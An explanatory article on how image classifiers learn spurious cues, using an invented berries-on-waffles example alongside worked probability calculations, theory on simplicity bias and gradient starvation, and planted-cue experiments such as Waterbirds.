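# Spurious correlations in image classifiers: how a cue such as berries on waffles is learned and detected

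## What makes the berry cue spurious

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "waffle", "pancake" or "omelette". Engineers supply photographs that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the people's. The classifier can learn to rely on anything that tends to appear with a label in those photographs, including things that are not part of the object. Researchers call such a correlation spurious when the classifier relies on it and, in their view, should not. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as typical cases.

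Suppose berries appear as a secondary object in many of a training set's waffle photographs but in few of its photographs of other foods. A classifier trained on this set may treat berries as evidence of a waffle and label a berry pancake, or even a bowl of berries, "waffle". This example is hypothetical, but researchers have documented similar cases. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) showed that several classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, label pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird" even when they contain no bird.

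### From photograph to label

A typical classifier has two parts, which *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) calls a feature extractor and a decision layer. The extractor turns the pixels into successive lists of numbers, called internal features. Each number rises when some pattern is present. The last list is the penultimate layer, which held 2,048 numbers in the network that Neuhaus and colleagues examined. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, and many respond to a mixture of patterns that has no simple name.

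The decision layer then computes a score for each class on the list, called a logit. It multiplies every feature by a weight that belongs to that class, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\phi_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that feature for class $k$, and $b_k$ is the constant. The softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. The classifier outputs these values as probabilities, which are positive and sum to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

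A toy classifier with two classes, three features and invented numbers shows how berries can affect the prediction. The waffle logit is 2 × grid + 1 × berries + 0.5 × browned surface, and the pancake logit is −1 × grid + 0.25 × berries + 1.5 × browned surface, with both constants at zero.

| Photograph | Grid | Berries | Browned surface | Waffle logit | Pancake logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
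| Plain waffle | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 | waffle |
| Plain pancake | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | pancake |
| Pancake with berries | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | waffle |
| Bowl of berries | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | waffle |

The toy classifier gets both plain foods right, and for sensible reasons. It gets the berry pancake wrong because the berries add four points to the waffle logit and only one to the pancake logit. It assigns the bowl of berries a 95% probability of being a waffle. The softmax only compares the listed classes with one another, so one of them must get the highest probability even though none of them is for berries. The 95% therefore does not mean that the picture probably contains a waffle. An engineer could add a "none of these" class or reject any image whose highest probability is low, but the second remedy would not catch this bowl because 95% is high.

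The fixed list of classes also affects what a label means during training. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a freshly caught tench, a freshwater fish. The 1,000 classes include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but neither "angler" nor "person", so the whole scene is labelled "tench". A photograph of a brunch table labelled "waffle" has the same problem, because the label doesn't indicate which pixels it refers to.

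### Correlated, spurious and harmful features

Neuhaus and colleagues concede that spurious features are hard to define properly, then define them in terms of sets. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, here a waffle, and let $S$ be the set of all images that contain some feature, here berries. Images of waffles with berries lie in the overlap, $C_k \cap S$. Images of berries without a waffle lie in $S \setminus C_k$, the part of $S$ outside $C_k$.

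A feature is *correlated* with a class when some images contain both the feature and an object of the class, and others contain the feature without the object. Taken literally, this condition is very weak, because one photograph of a waffle next to a fire extinguisher and one of a fire extinguisher alone would satisfy it. The intended meaning is that the feature occurs frequently with the object, but its presence does not imply the object's presence. A correlated feature becomes *spurious* when the classifier uses it as a feature of the class. It becomes *harmful* when it is enough to trigger the class prediction without the object in the image. Whether a feature is spurious or harmful therefore depends on the classifier, and can differ between two classifiers with the same training set. If berries raised the waffle logit but could never trigger the waffle prediction alone, they would be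 spurious but not harmful.

The opposite of a spurious feature is a core feature, such as the waffle's grid. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) define core features as always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as likely to occur with the object without being part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid". Their definition of spurious features is looser than that of Neuhaus and colleagues, since berries would be spurious for waffles even if no classifier had used them.

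It also assumes that people can agree on where the object ends, and sometimes they can't. On the Salient ImageNet website, five annotators judged what one internal feature for the class "waffle iron" responds to. Three said the iron itself, one said the foods around it, and one, with the lowest confidence of the five, said the plates. The waffle class would raise a similar difficulty, because berries are an accompaniment if "waffle" means a piece of baked batter, but arguably part of the waffle if it means a dish on a menu.

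### Two ways the cue misleads

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two failures that a harmful feature can produce. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier predicts class $k$ on everything in $C_k$ or $S$, when it should do so only on $C_k$. Examples are the bowl of berries labelled "waffle" and the bird feeder labelled "hummingbird". The classifier has to give every image some label, so a single wrong label would prove little, which is why the definition requires high confidence. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the problem, because test photographs normally come from the same source as the training photographs and each shows an object from one of the classes. The test set therefore lacks bowls of berries without waffles, and the classifier can score well despite this fault.

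A *spurious shared feature* involves a second class on the list, $C_l$. Waffles and pancakes both come with berries, but the training set has more photographs of waffles with berries than of pancakes with berries. The classifier therefore associates berries with "waffle" and mislabels the images in $C_l \cap S$, the pancakes with berries. A documented example is the jet of water in photographs of fireboats and fountains. It is more common in the fireboat photographs, and the classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". Test accuracy can reveal this failure because the test set includes fountains with water jets.

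The same cue can make a classifier name an object that is absent and miss one that is present. A hummingbird feeder has parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear in photographs of bees. Neuhaus and colleagues found pictures of bees sitting on a feeder that the classifiers labelled "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the available labels and the bees are in plain view.

Ye and colleagues' formal definition covers only the shared feature. They group images by class label and spurious attribute, and their example is an attribute that occurs in two classes. A berry pancake fits into one of these groups, but a bowl of berries does not, because no label on the list is correct for it. Accuracy on the worst group, a common measure in this field, therefore does not measure what the classifier does with a bowl of berries.

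A classifier can also miss an object because the usual cue is absent. Neuhaus and colleagues mention the well-known case of a cow on a beach, which classifiers fail to recognise because there is no grass. Failing to recognise a plain waffle because it has no berries would be the same kind of error. Such errors fall outside the definition of a harmful feature, and *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) explicitly excludes them, counting only cases where the cue is present and the object is not. Its example is a picture of a ski mask and the Alps, with no skis, that a model labels "ski".

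Writers often compare such classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s and seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small, unintended movements by the people asking the questions. Anders and colleagues titled their 2022 paper on debugging image models *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. The comparison fits best when a classifier has learned only the cue, which Neuhaus and colleagues treat as the worst case. It fits the toy waffle classifier less well, because Hans could not add at all, whereas the classifier recognises a plain waffle by its grid and has learned the berries as an additional cue.

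### The dispute over the word

In statistics, a correlation is usually called spurious if neither variable causes the other and the correlation arises by chance or from a third variable that affects both. A common test for causation is to change one variable and see whether the other changes. Putting berries on a pancake does not make it a waffle, so berries fail this test. The third variable might be the kind of meal, since people who order a sweet breakfast get both waffles and fruit.

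Bell and Wang point out two drawbacks of this definition for machine learning. First, a classifier learns from a fixed collection of photographs and cannot intervene on anything, so standard training cannot separate causal from non-causal correlations. Second, non-causal correlations can be useful. For example, the height of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon affects both. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, but someone might still predict tides reasonably well from night-time light.

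Many researchers therefore care more about whether a correlation lasts. Ye and colleagues write that such features are "spurious" because they tend to change when the data shift. Bell and Wang quote a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues that calls a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. Both Ye and colleagues and *Spawrious*, a benchmark of generated images, also describe spurious features as "non-predictive". A feature that correlates with the labels does predict them within the training set, so "non-predictive" must refer to data outside that set.

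Bell and Wang argue that if a correlation must hold under every possible distribution of images to avoid being spurious, then all correlations are spurious, because one can always imagine a distribution that breaks them. Somebody therefore has to choose which settings count. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), a study of vision transformers (a common type of image network), also leaves that choice open. It defines spurious correlations as features that the model relies on but that rarely occur with the class in an "unbiased environment". Berries may well be common on waffles worldwide, in which case the berry cue might not be spurious under this definition, even in a classifier that labels every bowl of berries "waffle".

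Bell and Wang reviewed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that researchers seldom address causation directly. They identify four looser standards: a model should use only correlations that are relevant to the task, that generalise to unseen data, that a human would use, or that do not harm people. (Neuhaus and colleagues call features "harmful" in a different sense.) These standards can conflict. Online abuse targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups have a stable correlation with abusive text, but a filter that relies on this correlation will penalise innocent mentions. A program that screens job applications the way a human recruiter does may reproduce the recruiter's prejudices.

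Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what the developer wanted. That seems right about the word "spurious", but anyone can check whether a classifier labels pictures of berries "waffle" by showing it such pictures, whatever the developer wanted. This is a good reason to prefer the narrower notion of a harmful feature when asking what a classifier has learned.

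### When context is fair evidence

Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people also use context, and that it makes them more confident in their judgements. A classifier that ignored everything except the object would do worse on some photographs. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), which analyses the remaining errors on ImageNet, counts mistakes from both over-reliance on context, where the surroundings suggest a class that isn't there, and lack of context, where the prediction makes no sense given the rest of the scene. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) separate "context" from "bias" when they sort the concepts in a dataset, using both a concept's relevance in meaning to the class and its statistical correlation with the label.

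A reasonable rough rule is to count berries as fair evidence for "waffle" when a blurred photograph shows a browned disc that could be a waffle or a pancake, provided that berries are more common on waffles where the classifier will be used. Under this rule, berries stop being fair evidence when they outweigh a clearly visible pancake, as the feeder outweighed the bees, or when they produce the label with no waffle or pancake in view. Where the classifier is used matters just as much, because in a café that serves berries only on its pancakes, the cue would favour the wrong label even in blurred photographs.

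## Why training rewards the cue: theory and a worked calculation

How much a classifier should rely on berries depends on how often they appear with each food. With invented frequencies, we can calculate exactly what a classifier gains and risks by using berries as a cue.

### A worked calculation

In an invented training set, half the photographs show waffles and half show pancakes. Berries appear on 60% of the waffles and 10% of the pancakes. A grid is visible on 70% of the waffles, since syrup or the camera angle hides it on the rest. A grid is also visible on 2% of the pancakes, perhaps from a ridged pan. Within each class, berries and a visible grid occur independently.

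Consider a pancake with berries and no visible grid. Of the waffles, 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% have this combination, and of the pancakes, 0.1 × 0.98 = 9.8%. The two classes are equally common, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{waffle} \mid \text{berries, no grid}) = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.098} \approx 0.65$$

A classifier that uses only these two features should therefore give this pancake a 65% probability of being a waffle. The same method gives the probabilities for the other combinations of features.

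| Visible in the photograph | Share of waffles | Share of pancakes | Probability of waffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid and berries | 42% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Grid only | 28% | 1.8% | 94% |
| Berries only | 18% | 9.8% | 65% |
| Neither | 12% | 88.2% | 12% |

Choosing the more probable class in each row means answering "waffle" whenever the image shows a grid or berries. This rule gets 88% of the waffles and 88.2% of the pancakes right, or about 88% overall. A rule that uses only the grid gets 70% of the waffles and 98% of the pancakes right, an average of 84%, so using the berries as well raises accuracy by about four percentage points.

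Suppose a café uses the classifier, and 60% of its pancakes carry berries. The rule that uses berries gets only 0.4 × 0.98 = 39% of the pancakes right, and its overall accuracy drops to about 64%. The grid-only rule stays at 84%, and it is more accurate than the berry rule once more than about 18% of pancakes carry berries. Even on the original photographs, where the berry rule has the higher average accuracy, it mislabels every berry pancake, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

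Training does not maximise accuracy directly. It usually minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over the photographs. The lowest possible loss is 0.39 with the grid alone and 0.31 with the grid and berries. The classifier that reaches 0.31 has the same form as the decision layer described earlier, with the grid and berries each equal to 1 if visible and 0 if not:

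$$\text{waffle logit} - \text{pancake logit} = -1.99 + 4.74 \times \text{grid} + 2.60 \times \text{berries}$$

A training procedure that works perfectly will therefore give berries a substantial positive weight. The cue is part of the best rule for the training distribution, and nothing in the training photographs indicates that it will fail in the café. The formula also gives a bowl of berries a 65% probability of being a waffle, even though it has no grid.

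A cue can help even when it adds no information beyond the core feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression in which the label depends only on the core feature, such as a boat, while a blue background merely correlates with it. Without a penalty on large weights, the model's learned reliance on the background averages zero. Engineers often add such a penalty because it reduces errors on new data, but splitting the weight between two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest loss on new data from the same source lies in a range where reliance on the cue is positive and still rising. Their proof assumes Gaussian data and enough examples relative to the number of inputs. They also showed that a very wide layer of fixed random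 features behaves like linear regression with an extra penalty, so a model can rely on the cue even when the engineer sets no penalty.

### Reliance beyond the optimum

The invented frequencies justify a berry weight of 2.60, but a real network may rely on the cue more than that. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) define this surplus as the model's reliance on the cue minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. In their synthetic data, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the cue 85%, but the cue's signal was 64 times as large. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, showed a surplus. It was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models.

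A model's use of a cue is hardest to explain when the core feature fully determines the label. If every waffle showed a grid and no pancake did, berries would add no information and their ideal weight would be zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that many image tasks are like this. For example, the hair colour in a portrait determines the label "blond". They note that ordinary training on such tasks still produces models that use cues. The usual explanations concern which features a network learns first and which of the many rules that fit the training data it ends up with.

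### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to prefer simple rules to complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece, while a "3-slab" feature, where one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, needs two.

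Their toy dataset has one linear feature and one 3-slab feature, each sufficient to determine the label, plus many inputs of pure noise. They proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns to use only the linear feature. With $k$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, the learned weights are approximately

$$|w_{\text{linear}}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{\text{slab}}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

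The weights on the slab feature barely move from their small random starting values. The proof requires many training examples, the hinge loss and a large $d$.

Networks can prefer a simple feature even when it is less predictive than a complex one. In another of Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets, a noisy linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of several 7-slab features allowed 100%. The networks used only the linear feature and stopped at about 95%. They were capable of learning the slab features, since networks of the same size reached 100% when the researchers removed the linear feature.

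Simplicity may not explain why an image network relies on berries rather than the waffle itself. Berries are simple blobs of colour, but a waffle's grid is a repeating texture, which may also be easy to detect, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that the earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature and therefore relied on partly artificial datasets. They supplied a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

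A newer account makes the preference depend on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. An ideal learner with $N$ examples chooses the model $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per label that it wastes compared with the true probabilities. With little data the first term dominates and a simple cue wins. With more data, a complex core feature can win if it predicts better. In tests on coloured handwritten digits, trained networks changed features in the order that the formula predicted.

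Collecting more photographs from the same source would not help in the worked example, where using berries as well as the grid saves about 0.12 bits per photograph. If the berry term took 100 bits to describe (another invented number), the total savings would exceed this after roughly 870 photographs, and every further photograph would strengthen the case for including the term. Marty and colleagues describe the same risk, that very large datasets can make complex cues worth learning even though they fail elsewhere.

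### Gradient starvation

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Under the log loss, a photograph's influence on the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. A waffle photograph that the classifier labels correctly with 50% probability has an influence of 0.5, and one at 99% has an influence of 0.01. If berries alone are enough to reach 99%, the classifier learns almost nothing more about grids from that photograph.

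*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it formally. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the fully trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

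A stronger berry cue would leave the trained network less responsive to grids. The paper proves that this happens when two features have unequal strengths and the network's learning of one affects its learning of the other. The proof assumes two classes and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an approximation for extremely wide networks in which the output is a linear function of the weights.

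Two criticisms limit what the theorem explains. It compares fully trained networks, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) observes that the proof does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem cannot separate a cue that dominates because it is common from one that dominates because it is easy to detect. Starvation can also be useful, since ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant one remains reliable.

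The same arithmetic can also favour the core feature. Suppose the model gives 95 berry waffles and 5 berry pancakes a 99% probability of being waffles. The waffles have a combined influence of 95 × 0.01 = 0.95, and the pancakes 5 × 0.99 = 4.95. The pancakes now dominate the adjustment and push the model away from the cue. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes this as the shortcut becoming saturated, and argues that it lets capable models overcome their simplicity bias.

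Whether starvation or saturation prevails seems to depend largely on how many exceptions the training set contains. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network without the NTK approximation. The label depends on the core feature, whether two inputs have the same sign, which no straight boundary can capture. A third input serves as the cue and matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The network learns the cue first and exponentially fast, and the growing cue then suppresses the core feature. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that fit the cue and to zero on the exceptions. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the core feature if the cue were absent.

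If the share of exceptions stays fixed, the picture is more hopeful. The cue stops growing, and in simulations the network eventually learned the core feature too, although it kept the cue in separate units. For an idealised network with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived the rate at which the core feature catches up:

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so catching up takes roughly four times as long with 1% exceptions. In the worked example, berries point to the wrong class in 25% of the photographs, so the correlation is far weaker than the near-perfect one the theorem requires.

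Other recent work supports the claim that cues often come first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on coloured digits learned colour early and shape later, and that randomness in the data can keep the cue dominant. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition, again in the NTK regime, under which the network learns the cue faster:

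$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the cue and the core feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. With $\alpha$ = 0.75, as in the worked example, berries would have to be more than twice as strong as the grid.

### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why models use cues even in tasks that seem to give them no reason to. They considered only easy tasks. In these tasks, the core features completely determine the label and have the same distribution in training and testing. The cue has two values and is independent of the core features within each class. The model receives the cue and the core features as separate inputs, so it does not have to disentangle them.

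They analysed linear classifiers, in particular the max-margin classifier. An example's margin is the classifier's score for it, counted as positive if the score favours the correct class. The max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, and gradient descent on the log loss approaches it if training continues indefinitely. In the simplest easy task, where the core feature is always +1 for waffles and −1 for pancakes, this classifier gives the cue zero weight however strong the correlation is, as long as some training examples break it. Image classifiers do learn such cues, so real data must differ from this task in some way.

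One difference is what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. On digits and small photographs, they found that classifying more examples by the core features takes larger weights, possibly because larger samples contain more unusual examples. A classifier can save on weights by letting the cue handle the majority and using the core features only for the exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify just the exceptions by their core features, divided by the size needed to classify everything that way. The weight on the cue then satisfies

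$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{cue}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. If the exceptions are as hard to classify as the whole set, $r$ is 1 and the upper bound is zero.

A statistical skew can cause trouble even without a geometric one, because training always stops at some point. At the start, all examples have a similar influence, so the first adjustments absorb the average correlation between cue and label. Later adjustments could remove it, but by then the gradients are small. If the cue matches the label with probability $p$, the cue's contribution to the score relative to the core features' contribution after training time $t$ is at most of order

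$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

A matching lower bound also falls only as $1/\ln t$, so halving the bound requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the images that fitted the cue, which changes the frequencies but not the geometry. The networks they trained then relied more on the cue.

On easy tasks, linear models use the cue only if at least one of the two skews is present. Nagarajan and colleagues expect further causes in deep networks and harder tasks, and conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure.

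### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can fit every training photograph, including the berry pancakes, without learning a rule that works on new photographs. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) suggest that such a network uses the cue for the common cases and memorises the exceptions, because this leaves less to memorise than relying on a noisy core feature.

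In their toy model, each example has a core feature, a cue and a large number of noise inputs. The noise is almost unique to each example, so a linear classifier can memorise an example by putting weight on its particular noise without affecting its other predictions. This enlarges the weights, and training favours the smallest weights that fit everything. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of exceptions and $\sigma^2$ the size of the noise. The squared size of the weights is then

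$$\text{using the cue:}\ \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \text{using the core feature:}\ \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

where the $\gamma$s are constants. When exceptions are rare, the cue is cheaper. Sagawa and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large model then gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. Their theorem demands an extreme imbalance, with no more than one exception in 2,001 examples, and a cue with far less noise than the core feature.

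In the worked example, a classifier trained on 10,000 photographs would have to memorise about 2,500 of them if it used only the berries, about 1,600 if it used only the grid, and about 1,190 if it used both. The theory therefore predicts that the classifier would use the berries in addition to the grid, not instead of it.

The effect of size also depends on the training method. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the worst group when training gave extra weight to rare groups, but that models of every size did badly without this weighting. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that under ordinary training, larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better, especially if they had been pre-trained on other images. The memorisation account is therefore not proof that bigger networks generally rely more on cues. Discarding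 examples from the common groups until all groups are equally large is a better test of the account, because it removes the advantage of using the cue. When Sagawa and colleagues did this, large models performed well on the worst group.

Puli and colleagues showed that a model can rely on a cue even when it has fewer weights than training examples. They trained a linear classifier with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input determined the label exactly, another was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The classifier got every training example right but scored below 40% when they reversed the cue's correlation with the label. Because the cue was large, the classifier needed only a small weight to use it, and it used the noise inputs to fit the exceptions. This appears to conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear models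 are nearly unbiased. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' data varied only along the cue and the core feature, so their models had no noise inputs to use for memorising.

Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on the cue to the preference for large margins, and propose loss functions that penalise margins above a threshold. In their linear task with fewer inputs than examples, they prove that a classifier with equal margins on all examples uses only the core feature. The losses also reduced reliance on cues in several image and language tasks.

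Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that margins are the whole story. They studied linear networks trained with squared error on data that fall into clusters, such as a large cluster of berry waffles and a small one of plain waffles. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight that the trained network puts on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

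$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{V + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $V$ the average variance within clusters. With centres at distance 1 and $V$ = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. If the examples within each cluster were identical, $V$ would be zero and both weights would be 1. Variation among photographs of the same kind is thus enough to favour the common cases, and Lim and colleagues showed that this preference can persist when training controls the margins.

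### From toy models to photographs

All these theorems assume data whose features are already specified. A network trained on photographs receives pixels and has to learn its own detectors for berries and grids. The theorems do not establish which detector it would learn first, or whether it would represent berries and grids separately.

Their conditions are also hard to check, because nobody can look up the strength of a berry cue, the number of straight pieces in a grid detector's boundary or the amount of noise in either. Lim and colleagues have begun to estimate predictability and availability on image datasets, where they found cues less predictive but more available than core features, but these estimates apply to particular datasets and networks. Several of the theorems also hold only for very large numbers of inputs or extremely rare exceptions, so they give little idea of what happens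 at the 25% disagreement in the worked example.

Finally, the proofs cover only images that belong to one of two classes. They can therefore predict errors on pancakes with berries, but not how a network will classify a bowl of berries, which belongs to neither class.

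## Experiments with planted cues

An experimenter who plants a cue in the training photographs knows which cue the classifier may have learned and how often it matched the label. For example, the experimenter could paste berries onto 95% of the waffles and 5% of the pancakes, train a classifier, and test it on photographs in which half of each food has berries. If the classifier does worse on plain waffles and berry pancakes than on berry waffles and plain pancakes, the berries influenced its answers.

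### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced Waterbirds, the best-known dataset of this kind, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

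| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common image network, already trained on ImageNet. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was only 60.0%. The average is still high because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so misclassifying 40% of them in the test lowers the average by only about half a percentage point. The network had evidently memorised the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning a rule that covers new ones.

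Some of the gap comes from waterbirds being rarer than landbirds, rather than from the background. An experiment in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) helps separate the two effects. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on the "wrong" background, then tested it on the same birds against both backgrounds.

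| Exceptions in training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

When 50% of the images are exceptions to the pairing, the background carries no information about the type of bird, but accuracy is still about 14 points lower on waterbirds than on landbirds. The pairing causes the further drop in accuracy from 84% to 46% for waterbirds on land.

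The bottom row shows that the network learned something about birds even without a single exception. It labeled 22% of the waterbirds on land "waterbird", but only 1% of the landbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would have given both groups that label at the same rate.

Newer designs still have this problem. In the same 2025 study, two vision transformers averaged 87% and 88% accuracy on the standard version of Waterbirds, but 65% and 66% on the worst group.

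### How few images are enough

A cue can be far rarer than the backgrounds in Waterbirds and still leave a trace. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern, such as a small square or noise spread over the whole image, to a few training images of one class. Their datasets of digits, clothes and small photographs each had at least 50,000 training images. To measure what the network had learned, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often

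$$f_c(\text{image with pattern}) - f_c(\text{image}) > \epsilon$$

where $f_c$ is the probability that the network gives to the marked class, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1 for ten classes. They call the share of images that pass this test the spurious score. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three marked training images were enough to raise the score significantly. Small local patterns generally had less effect. Accuracy on unmarked test images barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the cue.

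A rise of 0.1 in a probability often leaves the label unchanged, and the planted pattern never appeared in any other class, whereas some pancakes do have berries. These results therefore don't mean that three berry waffles would ruin a classifier. Yang and colleagues cite a closer natural parallel from earlier work. One photograph in a face dataset showed Tony Blair against a pink background, and the trained classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to images with pink backgrounds.

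Which images carry the cue also matters. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the images by the network's error early in training. They drew a line through 100 images of one class, 2% of that class, and trained a new network. They then tested it on images of a second class with the same line drawn through them.

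The network mislabelled almost none of these test images as the first class when the 100 marked training images were the easiest ones, but almost all of them when the marked images were the hardest. With the easy images, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped. Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern in a text classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicts another. They added "never" to 100 of the contradictions, out of more than 190,000 training examples. Accuracy on the worst group of test sentences containing the word was 55% when they had marked the easiest contradictions and 1% when they had marked the hardest.

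A likely reason is that images lose their influence on training once the network classifies them confidently. A hard image keeps its influence until the network learns to fit it, and the line makes that easy. By this reasoning, a classifier would learn the berry cue mainly from waffles whose grid is hidden under syrup, and much less from clearly visible ones.

Removing training images gives more direct evidence. Mulchandani and Kim trained a gender classifier on celebrity portraits in which only men wore eyeglasses. When they left out the hardest 10% of the men with eyeglasses, accuracy on women with eyeglasses improved greatly. It did not improve when they left out as many as 97% of the easiest.

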